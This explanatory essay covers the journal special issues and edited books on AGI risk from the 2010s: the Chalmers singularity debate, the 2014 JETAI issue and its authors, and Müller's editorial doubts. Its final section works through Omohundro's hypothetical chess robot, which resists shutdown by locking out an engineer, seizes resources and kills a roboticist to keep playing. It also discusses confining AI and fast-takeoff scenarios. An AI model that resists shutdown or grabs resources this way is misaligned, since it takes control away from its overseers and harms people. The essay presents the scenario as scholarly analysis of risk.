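# Early journal special issues on the risks of artificial general intelligence

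## Which journals published on AGI risk in the 2010s, and why did the subject need them?

Three academic journals published special issues on the risks of artificial general intelligence in the 2010s. The *Journal of Experimental & Theoretical Artificial Intelligence* (JETAI) was the first, in July 2014. *Informatica* followed in 2017 and *Big Data and Cognitive Computing* in 2019. A few other journals published single papers on the subject, and the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* ran a long debate in 2012 that touched on it.

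Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do most intellectual tasks about as well as a human or better. No such system existed when contributors to these journals began writing, and the AI of that time did narrow jobs, such as playing chess or flagging suspicious credit card payments. A superintelligence would greatly exceed human performance in nearly every domain. The contributors worried that AGI or a superintelligence might pose an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects.

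In *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, a survey of the field, Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) described two ways this could happen. In one, people hand more and more work and decisions to AGIs because they are cheaper and better, until it becomes very hard to replace them even if they stop obeying. In the other, AGIs suddenly become far more numerous or more intelligent, for instance because they can rewrite their own software. In both cases, indifference to human survival would be enough to cause disaster, even without malice. Sotala and Yampolskiy thought that even well-meaning designers might build an indifferent AGI, since nobody has managed to write down human values precisely. Researchers now use the term alignment for the underlying problem of making AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend.

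A special issue is a journal issue on one theme. Usually a guest editor proposes the theme and then either invites authors or issues a call for papers. Other researchers referee the submissions, and the guest editor uses their reviews to decide which papers to publish. For the JETAI issue, Müller's *Risks of general artificial intelligence* (2014) describes a double-blind review, in which authors and referees do not know each other's names, followed by a second reading of his own. The format suits a subject that has no journal of its own, because the editor has already decided that the topic is worth publishing. It also relies heavily on one person's judgment, and in a small field that person will often know most of the authors.

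### Where the arguments lived before 2012

The central argument goes back to a 1965 essay by the statistician I. J. Good. He imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that far outdoes the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine than people can, and that machine could design a better one still, leading to an "intelligence explosion". Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The philosopher David Chalmers omitted that condition when he quoted the passage in a 2010 article, *The Singularity*, and so did the physicist Uziel Awret (2012) in his *Introduction* to the debate over that article. Müller's editorial for the JETAI issue includes the condition.

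Good was an eminent academic, but according to Chalmers his essay got little notice at the time. Later discussion took place mostly on internet forums, in popular books and at workshops organized by the Singularity Institute, an independent nonprofit since renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Chalmers named a few academic exceptions. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had held symposia on superintelligent machines at Indiana in 1999 and Stanford in 2000, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom ran the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which had begun to organize events on the subject.

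The reference list in Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey gives a rough measure of how little of this work appeared in journals. Their correction to the list sets out 33 works by four of the most active writers: the AI researchers Ben Goertzel, Bill Hibbard and Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson. Only five were papers in academic journals, all from 2012. Twenty were essays, blog posts, wiki pages or reports on websites, four were conference papers, three were pieces in magazines or newsletters, and one was a book chapter. Yudkowsky, a founder of the Singularity Institute, wrote the book chapter and seven of the web documents.

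One of them is an example of what could appear on a website without peer review. In a 1996 essay, Yudkowsky supposed that computing speed doubles with every two years of design work. Once human-level machines do that work, the first doubling takes two years. The designers then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The intervals 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … add up to four years, so speed would pass every finite level within that time. Chalmers pointed out that physics would stop the process well before infinity, though perhaps far above human speed. He also noted that Yudkowsky had since marked the essay obsolete and no longer endorsed its estimate of a singularity by 2021.

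### What the writers hoped to gain

People in the Singularity Institute's circle disagreed over whether publishing in journals was worth the effort. In early 2011 Luke Muehlhauser, who became the institute's director later that year, argued that it should. He wrote that the institute had no papers in established peer-reviewed journals, and that such papers would bring credibility with academics and donors, as well as criticism from people outside the circle. Soon afterwards he posted the opposite case on the forum LessWrong, in *Reasons for SIAI to not publish in mainstream journals* (2011). He argued that articles on websites seemed to have had more readers and more effect than their journal versions, that journal papers took a lot of time, money and expertise, and that reviewers had biases and disliked novelty. He added that it was easier to work with academics who had already met the requirements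 for publishing, as the institute's researcher Carl Shulman was doing.

The replies under that post show what people thought a journal was for. One reader reported that a philosophy student at Rutgers had just written a dissertation with three acknowledged inspirations, Mill's *On Liberty*, Rawls's *Theory of Justice* and Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI*, which the institute had put on the web in 2001. That seems to show that the web was enough, although the same reader favored journals. Another reader made what seems a stronger argument, that specialists can judge an unrefereed paper for themselves, but a newcomer cannot tell whether the author has misdescribed rival positions or picked the literature to suit, so peer review is a useful sign that somebody has checked. Someone else brought up Grigori Perelman, who had posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture online. But Perelman was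 already a known mathematician, and other mathematicians could check his proof, whereas there was no comparable way to check a forecast about superintelligence.

One commenter wondered whether the two institutes had divided the work, with Oxford writing for journals and the Singularity Institute not doing so. Something like that happened in 2012, and Shulman got into print with a paper he wrote with Bostrom.

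The academics talked mostly about rigor. Chalmers wanted to state the argument in numbered premises so that opponents would have to say which one they rejected. He also wanted philosophers and scientists to know the argument existed. The call for papers for the JETAI issue, which Müller reprints, included the question of how to ensure "scientific rigour in this non-experimental academic field".

Muehlhauser had a point about the time journal publication takes. Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey first came out as a MIRI technical report in 2013. They submitted it to *Physica Scripta*, a physics journal, in April 2014, and it appeared that December. By then Bostrom had published his book *Superintelligence*, and they explained in a footnote that they had not had time to take proper account of it.

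### Chalmers and his critics, 2010 to 2012

Chalmers, best known for his work on consciousness, gave a talk on the intelligence explosion in New York in 2009 and turned it into a 59-page article for the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*. "Singularity" had several meanings by then, and he used it for Good's explosion alone. He wrote AI for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, AI+ for one more intelligent than any person, and AI++, or superintelligence, for one as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. His argument has three premises:

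1. AI will exist within centuries.
2. AI+ will follow within decades of AI.
3. AI++ will follow within decades of AI+.

Each premise includes the qualification "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to make other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a decision to halt the research. If the premises hold, superintelligence will arrive within centuries unless a defeater prevents it.

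Chalmers supported the first premise by arguing that the brain is a machine whose workings people will eventually be able to copy in software, and that evolution had already produced human intelligence by a mechanical process. For the second, he argued that any method that yields AI, such as programming, machine learning or artificial evolution, can probably be extended to produce slightly more intelligent systems. The third rests on what he called the proportionality thesis, that an increase in a system's intelligence brings an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. If a machine of intelligence *I* can always design one of intelligence *I* + δ, where δ is a fixed amount, then after *n* generations the level is *I* + *n*δ, which grows without limit.

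At the closing party of a 2010 consciousness conference in Tucson, Chalmers and Awret agreed that Chalmers's paper *The Singularity* would make a good target for a special issue. As guest editor, Awret asked philosophers, AI researchers, science fiction writers and others for commentaries, and received enough for two issues. In his reply, also called *The Singularity* (2012), Chalmers counted 26 contributions. The contributors included nine academic philosophers and eight AI researchers. About four papers wholeheartedly endorsed a singularity as likely, about eleven were sympathetic, three were mildly skeptical and about seven rejected the idea.

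The AI researcher Drew McDermott disputed the third premise. He argued that improvements can continue forever without passing a fixed limit, if each is sufficiently smaller than the last. If each gain is half the one before, for example, the total never exceeds twice the first gain. Chalmers answered that his definitions already excluded this, because each level had to be at least δ above the previous one. This is arithmetically correct but does little to address the underlying worry, since a skeptic can doubt that a machine will always manage another δ. Chalmers accepted that the premise was open to question and said that the success of his case might depend largely on this point. He was mildly disappointed that no commentator had concentrated on the proportionality thesis.

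Chalmers also repeated a parody of Good's argument that he had heard from a teacher in an audience at Berkeley. In the parody, a superteacher is someone taught to surpass every existing teacher. Training teachers is part of teaching, so a superteacher could train still better teachers and start a "teaching explosion", which nobody expects to happen. Chalmers explained that a teacher who is ten percent better may not produce pupils who are ten percent better, and that the brain's capacity sets limits. Defenders of Good's argument therefore have to show that designing machines is different in these respects. Chalmers thought they could argue this, but he did not claim to have settled it.

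Other critics said Chalmers had the wrong idea of intelligence. The neuroscientist Susan Greenfield stressed understanding, and the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen stressed the body and its surroundings. Chalmers replied that engineers could give an AI a robot body and companions, and that his argument works equally well if "understanding" replaces "intelligence" throughout. McDermott and the philosopher Daniel Dennett thought people had more important things to talk about, such as environmental catastrophe and dependence on the internet. Chalmers replied that even a 1% chance of a singularity within a century would justify having a hundred people think hard about it, and that this would still leave millions to work on the environment.

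Risk got much less attention. By Chalmers's count, twelve papers dealt mainly with whether AI or a singularity would come, and only three with how best to handle one. Goertzel proposed an "AI Nanny", a mildly superhuman system that would watch over humanity and hold back further development until people understood it better. Chalmers objected that a nanny is harder to build than an ordinary AI of the same level, so somebody would probably have built an ordinary system one level higher by the time it was ready. Hanson wanted to rely on contracts and law, much as older generations depend on younger ones to honor their promises. Chalmers doubted that humans would have enough to offer such machines, or that the machines would have much reason to respect human courts, and he pointed to what has happened when invading societies met indigenous ones. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, examined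 how to confine an AI and held that nobody should ever release it. Chalmers disagreed because he thought someone would probably build an unconfined system sooner or later, and it would be better if the first one were benign.

The debate produced a carefully stated argument and drew some well-known opponents, but it included only a few pages on what to do. Awret republished the two issues in 2016 as a book, also titled *The Singularity*. Müller wrote in 2014 that the word "singularity" was "pretty much discredited in academic circles", except in Chalmers's work and the debate that followed, and that no author in the JETAI issue used it for the future of AI.

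### *Minds and Machines*, 2012

Bostrom's "The Superintelligent Will" appeared in 2012 in a special issue of *Minds and Machines* on the philosophy of AI, which Müller guest-edited. The paper used the plainer vocabulary that Müller preferred. The other papers were on different questions. For example, the longtime AI critic Hubert Dreyfus wrote about the field's habit of mistaking a first step for steady progress.

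Bostrom defended two claims. The first, the orthogonality thesis, is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a brilliant machine could care only about something trivial. The second is that agents with very different final goals will share certain subgoals, such as staying in existence and gaining resources, because these help with nearly any goal. Many later authors call these subgoals instrumental drives. Together, the claims give a reason to expect trouble from a superintelligence whose goals nobody has chosen with care. Its intelligence would not guarantee wisdom, and the second claim suggests that it would compete with people for resources whatever its goals.

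Chalmers had made a similar distinction in 2010 between a "Humean" view, on which an AI's values are largely independent of its intelligence, and a "Kantian" view, on which a rational machine can revise its values by reasoning. Awret reports that Chalmers and most AI researchers leaned toward the Humean view. Bostrom's paper turned that view into a named thesis that other authors could cite or attack.

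Later in 2012, *Minds and Machines* also published "Thinking Inside the Box", on how to control an AI that only answers questions. Both papers appear in a list of venues that had published on AGI safety, which LessWrong users maintained until 2018. The list's examples come from about ten journals, including *AI & Society* and *Physica Scripta*, so an interested reader would have had to check many journals. The table lists the three issues on risk first, then issues on other themes that included some work on risk.

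| Journal | Year | Guest editors | Theme | Papers, without editorials | Share on risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Journal of Experimental & Theoretical Artificial Intelligence* | 2014 | Vincent Müller | Risks of general artificial intelligence | 9 | Whole issue |
| *Informatica* | 2017 | Ryan Carey, Matthijs Maas, Nell Watson, Roman Yampolskiy | Superintelligence | At least 5 | Whole issue |
| *Big Data and Cognitive Computing* | 2019 | Roman Yampolskiy, Allison Duettmann | Artificial superintelligence: coordination and strategy | Several | Whole issue |
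| *Journal of Consciousness Studies* (two issues) | 2012 | Uziel Awret | The singularity | 26 | 3 mainly on handling it |
| *Minds and Machines* | 2012 | Vincent Müller | Philosophy of AI | 5 | 1 |
| *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence* | 2013 | Randal Koene, Diana Deca | Brain emulation | 7 | 1 |

### The journal with AGI in its name

The *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence* (JAGI) does not mention safety in its statement of scope, although its title suggests it would be the natural place for papers on AGI risk. It has come out since 2009, and Pei Wang of Temple University edits it. The Artificial General Intelligence Society, which owns the journal, describes AGI as a field that aims to build "thinking machines" and welcomes papers on the details of AGI systems if they relate those details to intelligence as a whole.

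The contents lists support this. For 2009, the dblp bibliography lists three technical papers and an editorial. For 2010, it lists a paper on a benchmark, then a special issue on cognitive architectures, which are general designs for how the parts of a mind fit together. No volume is dated 2011.

The first paper on risk, in dblp's list for 2012, is Hibbard's "Model-based Utility Functions", on how to define an agent's goals so that the agent does not corrupt them. It came out in an ordinary issue. The next issue carried a review of cognitive architectures, with commentaries that Duch, Tan and Franklin (2012) edited as *Cognitive Architectures and Autonomy*. The last issue of the year was a special issue on self-programming. Software that rewrites itself is what drives Good's intelligence explosion, but none of the issue's four papers mentions danger or control in its title.

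In 2013 JAGI ran two more special issues. One, with two items on its contents page, was on the "conceptual commitments" of AGI systems, meaning the assumptions about the mind that their designers build in. The other was on whole brain emulation, software that reproduces a particular brain's working in enough detail to behave as that brain would. The last of its eight items is "Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?", by Peter Eckersley and Anders Sandberg, the second and final paper on risk. dblp's list for 2013 has no others on risk, though the emulation issue also includes a short article on the legal personhood of AIs and emulated humans.

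After that the journal published fewer papers. The 2015 volume in dblp was a themed issue on computational creativity, with papers on song lyrics and word puzzles. For 2014 and 2016 through 2019, dblp lists ten papers in total, with only one in 2017. Wang's article "On Defining Artificial Intelligence" appeared in 2019 and led to a special issue of commentaries, which dblp dates to February 2020. Yampolskiy wrote one of the commentaries, but the issue's theme was how to define AI.

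JAGI published 43 papers from 2009 to 2019, not counting editorials and commentaries. Judging by titles and subjects, two were about risk, and none of the special issues was. Because the journal was small, the count is better evidence of what its editors and authors were working on than of any policy against the topic. The same community was willing to discuss risk in person. The AGI Conference's 2011 schedule lists an afternoon workshop on the ethics of advanced AGI, where Shulman spoke on risk-averse preferences as a safety technique and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro spoke on design principles for safe AGI. In December 2012 the conference met in Oxford alongside a separate event on the impacts and risks of AGI, whose papers went to JETAI.

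## How was the 2014 issue put together, and who wrote in it?

AGI-Impacts, the conference whose papers went to JETAI, took place at St Anne's College, Oxford, on December 10 and 11, 2012. Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) organized it and hosted AGI-12, that year's AGI Conference, in the same week. In a University of Oxford press release, *Conference to examine dangers of artificial intelligence*, Bostrom said the two belonged together because safety, ethics and social impact were essential ingredients of AGI work and "cannot be sprinkled on later".

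In the Future of Humanity Institute's *Call for Papers*, the organizers asked for abstracts of 400 to 800 words by the end of August 2012. They wanted papers on how to predict the impact of intelligent machines, which lines of research to avoid, and whether methods of controlling AGI could lead to practical security protocols. They promised to publish a selection in a special volume of JETAI in 2013. The Singularity Institute added a $1,000 prize for the best AGI safety paper at either conference. The prize went to Hibbard's "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors", according to MIRI's *Four Articles Added to Research Page* (2013). Hibbard had presented that paper at AGI-12, so it is not in the JETAI issue.

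In his editorial, Müller thanked two sponsors, an organization called Saving Homo Sapiens and the European Network for Cognitive Systems, Interaction and Robotics. He had coordinated the European network himself, according to his biography on CRC Press's page for *Risks of Artificial Intelligence*. He also thanked the AGI researchers for their openness to questions of security, citing as evidence that most of the roughly 150 people at their meeting had stayed on for AGI-Impacts. That is weaker evidence than it looks, because they were already in Oxford and, according to ILLC's *News and Events* page, got in free.

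### From 39 submissions to nine papers

The organizers received 39 submissions by the deadline and accepted 11 of them, or 28%, after double-blind review. Omohundro and the security expert Bruce Schneier also gave keynote talks. Nine papers were published. Eight came from the accepted submissions, about one in five of the original 39, and the ninth was Omohundro's, based on his keynote. Schneier did not turn his talk into a paper. To be published, authors had to deliver a manuscript on time and then pass a further review by Müller, who also checked the texts with plagiarism software. He does not say how many papers were lost at each step.

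The 28% may make the selection sound stricter than it was. If the referees worked from the abstracts the call had asked for, they chose among summaries of a page or two and left Müller to do most of the judging of the full papers. He also knew several of the authors well. The call lists five organizers: Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom, Müller, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Anders Sandberg. Müller edited the issue, and three of the others have papers in it. Blind review gives some protection against favoritism at the first stage, but Müller's second reading was almost certainly not blind.

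Not every talk became a paper. The forum post *2012 Winter Intelligence Conference videos available* lists a recorded talk by Shulman on whether people could use untrustworthy brain emulations to make trustworthy ones, but the issue has no corresponding paper.

Publication took longer than the organizers had promised. The journal received *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, by Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014), in March 2013, accepted it four weeks later and put it online a year after that. Armstrong wrote in a forum post, *AI prediction case study 2*, that "sharp deadlines" had kept the three from posting a draft on LessWrong and collecting comments first, which he considered the ideal procedure. They posted it there afterwards instead.

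In February 2013, *Autonomous Technology and the Greater Human Good* (Omohundro, 2013) gave the volume's name as "Impacts and Risks of Artificial General Intelligence". Müller dropped "impacts" from the title because most of the submissions were about risks. The nine papers went online between April 8 and May 15, 2014, and the issue is dated July.

### The twelve authors

| Author | Field | Subject in the issue | Position around 2014, and later work |
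|---|---|---|---|
| Steve Omohundro | Physics, computer science | Why harmless goals can lead to harmful behavior | President of Self-Aware Systems, Palo Alto; later a research scientist at Meta, then founder of Beneficial AI Research |
| Stuart Armstrong | Mathematics, philosophy | The record of AI predictions | FHI; later at Aligned AI, an Oxford startup |
| Kaj Sotala | Cognitive science | Same paper | MIRI; later the Center on Long-Term Risk, then emotion coach and writer |
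| Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh | Genomics | Same paper | FHI; later ran the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, Cambridge |
| Ted Goertzel | Sociology | The path from narrow to general AI | Rutgers University, Camden |
| Miles Brundage | Science policy | The limits of machine ethics | Doctoral student, Arizona State University; later led policy research at OpenAI |
| Roman Yampolskiy | Computer science | How to keep agents from corrupting their goals | University of Louisville; guest-edited the 2017 and 2019 special issues |
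| Ben Goertzel | Mathematics, AI | A design for keeping goals stable during self-improvement | Novamente, an AI company; later chief executive of SingularityNET |
| Alexey Potapov and Sergey Rodionov | AI | Agents that learn values from others | Partners in a small AGI project, AIDEUS; Potapov later joined SingularityNET |
| András Kornai | Mathematical linguistics | Whether rational agents must become moral | SZTAKI, a computer science institute in Budapest |
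| Anders Sandberg | Computational neuroscience | The ethics of brain emulation | FHI, until it closed in 2024 |

Most of the twelve already belonged to the small circle discussing AGI risk. Three worked at FHI. Sotala joined the Singularity Institute as a research fellow in late 2012, according to *Three new papers on AI risk*, a forum post that also lists a paper by Yampolskiy and Joshua Fox among the work of the institute's research associates. Omohundro has an entry on MIRI's website. Ben Goertzel lists the chairmanship of the Artificial General Intelligence Society in his CV (Goertzel (2021)), and Ted Goertzel is his father. Potapov and Rodionov were trying to build AGI. Brundage and Kornai seem to have come from outside the circle, and they wrote the two papers that deal most directly with moral philosophy.

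The overlap is understandable, since a young field has to start with the people who are interested in it, but it made the issue a weak test of whether the arguments could persuade outsiders. None of the nine papers is devoted to arguing that concern about AGI risk is mistaken, although Kornai offers a reason for optimism. The Chalmers debate, by contrast, had included several outright opponents.

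Few of the authors worked in machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs improve by learning from data. Omohundro had the strongest record in it. In his biography, *Innovative Ideas for a Better World*, he lists early work on neural attention systems, lip reading and image search, but by 2014 he was running a small company and writing about safety. Kornai's research group in Budapest worked on language technology. Judging by Müller's summaries, nobody in the issue trained a learning system and studied its behavior. The authors mostly reasoned about ideal agents, which was a natural way at the time to write about machines that did not exist.

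### Müller's case for the subject, and his doubts about it

Müller used a comparison to justify a journal issue about a technology that nobody had built. If there were a 3% chance that your plane would crash, you would not board it. He argued that a 3% chance is also enough to motivate research when the stakes include human extinction, and that most scientific or philosophical work has much less to offer. A reader could accept this argument without believing that the AGI researchers were on the right path.

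A passenger who gets off loses a trip and escapes the whole risk. Research on AGI also takes few resources, but nobody knows how much of the risk it removes. Let *p* be the chance of disaster, *r* the share of it that an action removes, *L* the loss, and *C* the value of what the action gives up. The action is worth taking if *p* × *r* × *L* is greater than *C*. For the passenger *r* is 1, whereas for a journal issue it might be one in a million. With *p* at 3% and seven billion lives at stake, the expected gain is 0.03 × 0.000001 × 7,000,000,000, or 210 lives, which is well worth the time of a dozen authors. So the argument can hold even when *r* is very small. It fails if *r* is zero, and if *r* is negative the action adds to the risk, for instance because talk of superintelligence attracts people into building it.

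The 3% itself is harder to defend. Müller simply supposed it, whereas people can estimate the chance of a plane crash from past flights. The one estimate he took from data came from a survey he had run with Bostrom, in which technical experts thought it more likely than not that machines would surpass humans in nearly all respects by 2050. To get from that forecast to the risk of disaster, he also needed the chance that such machines would cause one. If the chance that they arrive is 50%, the chance that they then cause extinction must be 6% to give 3% overall, and the editorial has no evidence for the 6%. Without such evidence, the same multiplication would justify research into any imagined cause of human extinction. The papers, especially Omohundro's, support the figure better because they try to explain why a disaster would be likely. Chalmers's 1% argument lacks the same evidence, though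 he did at least say how much effort he was asking for.

Müller also wanted to separate the subject from its reputation. Only one submission had used "singularity" in its title or subtitle, which he took as a sign that serious authors preferred more specific terms. He associated the word with transhumanism and with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose predictions, he thought, equated intelligence with computing power and ignored the risks. He also complained that discussions of the singularity were full of "amateurism and vitriolic exchanges". Avoiding the word was sensible for anyone who wanted academics to keep reading, but it does little to settle the argument, because several of the replacement terms, including "intelligence explosion", refer to the same idea that Chalmers had defended under the old name.

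More fundamentally, Müller questioned the papers' shared assumption that a superintelligence will be an agent with goals, "rather like us". He wrote that the usual proposals, which were to make it friendly, to confine it, or to trust that it would be good, all depend on this assumption, but it might have no goals or no individuality. He cited critics of AI such as Dreyfus and the philosopher John Searle, along with more recent work in cognitive science, as grounds for thinking that AI is unlikely to achieve full agency. He also asked whether anything can have goals without being able to feel pain and pleasure. If not, people must treat any machine that has goals ethically.

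Müller distinguished goals from a "technical 'utility function'", a rule that gives each outcome a number, which the agent tries to make as large as possible. A chess program already chooses moves by scoring positions, and nobody thinks it suffers when it loses. A program that chose actions in the world the same way could be dangerous whether or not it felt anything, so the question about feelings matters mainly for how people should treat such machines. A more serious worry for the special issue is that a superintelligence might not be organized around a utility function at all. If so, the papers by Omohundro, Yampolskiy and Ben Goertzel analyze a kind of machine that may never exist.

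Near the end Müller asked whether rigorous work was even possible yet. Nobody knew what form a general AI would take, or whether the step from fairly good AI to superintelligence would be slow enough to prepare for. He also suggested that something far more intelligent than the people studying it may remain unfathomable to them however much they learn. He feared that the work would look "more like theological speculation than like science or analytic philosophy". He was right about the first two difficulties, but the third, which he admitted needed clarification, is too sweeping. A weak chess player cannot foresee a champion's moves but can be fairly sure of losing, and most of the papers needed only a general prediction of that kind.

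Müller introduced the volume by wondering whether its subject allows rigorous work, which is unusual for an editor. His modest defense was that cautious progress was better than nothing.

### The 2016 book

The publisher suggested turning the issue into a book after readers showed interest. Müller (2016) reprinted all nine papers in *Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, revised his editorial and added two chapters. By then Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had brought the subject to a much larger audience, and some AI researchers had begun to object. Müller quoted a statement by the current and past presidents of the main academic AI association, who thought doomsday scenarios belonged more to science fiction but urged their colleagues to help identify and study the risks.

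Daniel Dewey, who had helped FHI run the 2012 conference, wrote the first new chapter, "Long-Term Strategies for Ending Existential Risk from Fast Takeoff". A fast takeoff is a rise from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence that happens too quickly for people to respond. Dewey started from the premise that if every AI project carries some risk of a disastrous takeoff, humanity's chance of survival shrinks for as long as such projects continue. At a risk of 1% a year, for example, the chance of surviving a century is about 37%. Somebody therefore has to end the dangerous period, because making one project safe does not remove the risk from the others. He considered four ways to do it: international coordination, an AI that acts on its own to prevent further takeoffs, a human project that uses AI to do the same, and some other decisive technological advantage.

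The arithmetic depends on the yearly risk staying roughly constant. If developers learn from one another and the risk falls fast enough, the chance of survival levels off instead of sinking toward zero. But Dewey was concerned with the machines everyone else would build, a question the 2014 papers had mostly passed over because they focused on how to build one safe machine.

Mark Bishop, a professor of cognitive computing at Goldsmiths in London, contributed the dissent that the journal issue had lacked. His chapter was titled "Singularity, or How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love Artificial Intelligence". According to Müller's summary, Bishop saw no good reason to fear existential risk from AI and thought people should worry about dangers they knew were coming, such as its military use. He held that machines will never reach superintelligence because they will lack consciousness, understanding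 and insight. The best-known argument that machines will lack understanding is Searle's Chinese room, in which a person who knows no Chinese follows a rulebook for answering Chinese messages with Chinese symbols. Even if the answers are perfect, the person understands none of them. Searle concluded that running a program does not produce understanding.

Even if Searle is right, Bishop must also show that machines without understanding will perform worse, which is a prediction about engineering. In Searle's thought experiment the answers are as good as a Chinese speaker's, so a lack of understanding does not by itself make a system less capable, and the danger would come from its capability. Bishop's view also doesn't rule out Müller's 3%. Someone who is 90% sure that Bishop is right, and who sees a 30% chance of disaster if he is wrong, still faces an overall chance of 3% and would have to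 be much surer to ignore the risk.

Müller thought the two new chapters showed a divide opening between "normal ethics" and "existential risks", and he criticized both camps. He noted that Bostrom had dismissed consciousness and mental content in a footnote, and that Bishop's side could not be certain that superintelligence would never come. He wrote that as long as both outcomes were possible, people should look into the consequences while taking the arguments about limits into account.

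Müller opened the book by claiming that it was the first edited volume on the risks of AI and came from the first conference on them. The first claim is doubtful because *Singularity Hypotheses* (Eden, Moor, Søraker and colleagues, 2012), a Springer book of 20 chapters, had already devoted one of its four parts to "Concerns About Artificial Superintelligence". The table of contents on the book's site, *The Singularity Hypothesis*, lists five chapters in that part, including one by Omohundro, one by Yampolskiy and Fox, and Yudkowsky's "Friendly Artificial Intelligence". A sixth chapter, on the threat of an adversarial AGI driven by rewards, is in another part. Müller knew of *Singularity Hypotheses*, since he cited it in both editorials and used its commentaries as his example of vitriolic exchanges. Those commentaries follow 17 of the 20 chapters, so its authors faced critics in print in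 a way that the JETAI authors did not.

The claim is still defensible if it means the first collection entirely about risk, because most of *Singularity Hypotheses* covers other topics, such as whether a singularity will happen and what might become of humans afterwards. The claim about the conference needs a similar reading, because the AGI Conference had already held its 2011 ethics workshop, and *Singularity Hypotheses* includes a chapter by Eric Horvitz on an earlier panel about AI's long-term future. The publisher describes the 2020 paperback more carefully, as "one of the first books" on the subject (Müller, 2020, *Risks of Artificial Intelligence*).

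## Why did Steve Omohundro think a chess-playing machine could be dangerous?

Omohundro thought that a machine built only to win chess games would have good reason to stop people from switching it off. In "Autonomous technology and the greater human good", his paper for the JETAI issue, he argued that much the same is true of machines with almost any simple goal. In his view, competition pushes people to build machines that act on their own, good engineering makes those machines roughly rational, and rational machines acquire subgoals that bring them into conflict with people.

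### Why anyone would build one

Omohundro posted most of the preprint on his blog in excerpts, including *The Safe-AI Scaffolding Strategy is a positive way forward* (Omohundro, 2013). He first argued that a system that waits for a person to approve each new action can go no faster than the person, which is too slow for high-frequency trading or for Israel's Iron Dome missile defense. He cited a forecast in a 2010 US Air Force report that people would be the weakest link in many military systems by 2030, and a 2011 Defense Department report that listed full autonomy as the ultimate goal for ground robots. Software is also cheap to copy, so a business that needs no staff can multiply at little cost. He expected very powerful autonomous systems "within the next decade or so".

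Omohundro also used Iron Dome to show why designers would make such systems rational. The goal "Prevent incoming missiles from causing harm" is inadequate because it ignores the cost of interception. Each interception uses two missiles at $50,000 apiece, while the incoming rocket may have cost a few hundred dollars and be heading for an empty field. The control system therefore has to weigh the expected harm against $100,000. A rocket with a 2% chance of doing $10 million of damage is worth shooting down, because the expected damage is $200,000. If the chance is 0.5%, the expected damage is $50,000 and it is better to let the rocket land.

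Economists generalize this with a utility function. The expected utility of an action *a* is

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*s*) × U(*a*, *s*),

where the sum runs over the possible states of the world *s*, P(*s*) is the probability of each, and U(*a*, *s*) is the utility of taking the action in that state. A rational system, in Omohundro's sense, takes the action with the highest expected utility.

No real system can do the whole calculation. With *S* possible sensations, *A* possible actions and *N* time steps, it takes about *N* × *S*^*N* × *A*^*N* operations, which is already 10^21 if all three numbers are ten. Omohundro accepted that real systems would only approximate rationality. He argued that as computing power grows, the best design it can support moves from fixed responses through learning and deliberation toward full rationality. He also argued that sufficiently powerful approximations have the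 same dangerous subgoals.

### The chess robot's arithmetic

Omohundro called these instrumental subgoals "drives" because a system will act on them unless something explicitly contradicts them. He grouped them into gaining resources, becoming more efficient, self-improvement, and self-protection, which includes the system making copies of itself.

Omohundro's example was a robot whose utility function rewards winning as many chess games as possible against good players. Invented numbers can illustrate how this goal leads to a drive to protect itself. Suppose the robot plays ten games a day, wins 60% of them, and counts its wins over the 1,000 days that start tomorrow. If nobody interferes, it can expect 6,000 wins. If there is a 50% chance that an engineer will switch it off for good tonight, it can expect only 3,000. If locking the engineer out would cut that chance to 10%, it can expect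 5,400 wins by doing so. An expected-utility maximizer would therefore lock the engineer out, even if it had no fear of death or wish to live.

The same arithmetic gives the robot a reason to acquire resources. If it spends the first 100 days acquiring computing power instead of playing, and then wins 90% of its games, its expected wins rise from 6,000 to 900 × 10 × 0.9 = 8,100. The total is the same whether it rents the computers or breaks into someone else's. In Omohundro's scenario, the robot goes on to rob banks and kills a roboticist who keeps trying to unplug it, because nothing in its utility function "gives a negative weight to murder". He compared it to "a paranoid human sociopath fixated on chess".

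### What happens when the assumptions change

This result is sensitive to its assumptions. The table shows the expected utility of allowing the shutdown and of resisting it when one or two assumptions change at a time.

| Assumption | Allow shutdown | Resist | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 3,000 | 5,400 | Resist |
| Only today's games count | 6 | 6 | No difference |
| Ten wins are enough, and the robot has them | 10 | 10 | No difference |
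| Resistance works 40% of the time | 3,000 | 2,400 | Allow |
| Resisting costs a penalty of 5,000 | 3,000 | 400 | Allow |
| Same penalty, but wins count for 10,000 days | 30,000 | 49,000 | Resist |

A robot with a short horizon would still have a reason to resist shutdown unless the horizon ended before the shutdown. If it counted only the next ten days, it would still expect 54 wins from resisting and 30 from giving in. But it would have no reason to spend 100 days gathering computers, so the drive for resources depends on a much longer horizon than the drive for self-protection does.

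A bounded goal helps only after the robot has reached it, because until then the robot has the usual reason to stay switched on. Even afterwards, a strict maximizer that is only 99.9% sure of its count can gain a little by staying on to check, unless its designers penalize extra effort. The philosopher Adam Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, used a goal like the chess robot's, one unit of utility for every game won, as an example of a goal with no limit on time, place or number. He thought somebody would have to argue that AGIs are likely to have such goals.

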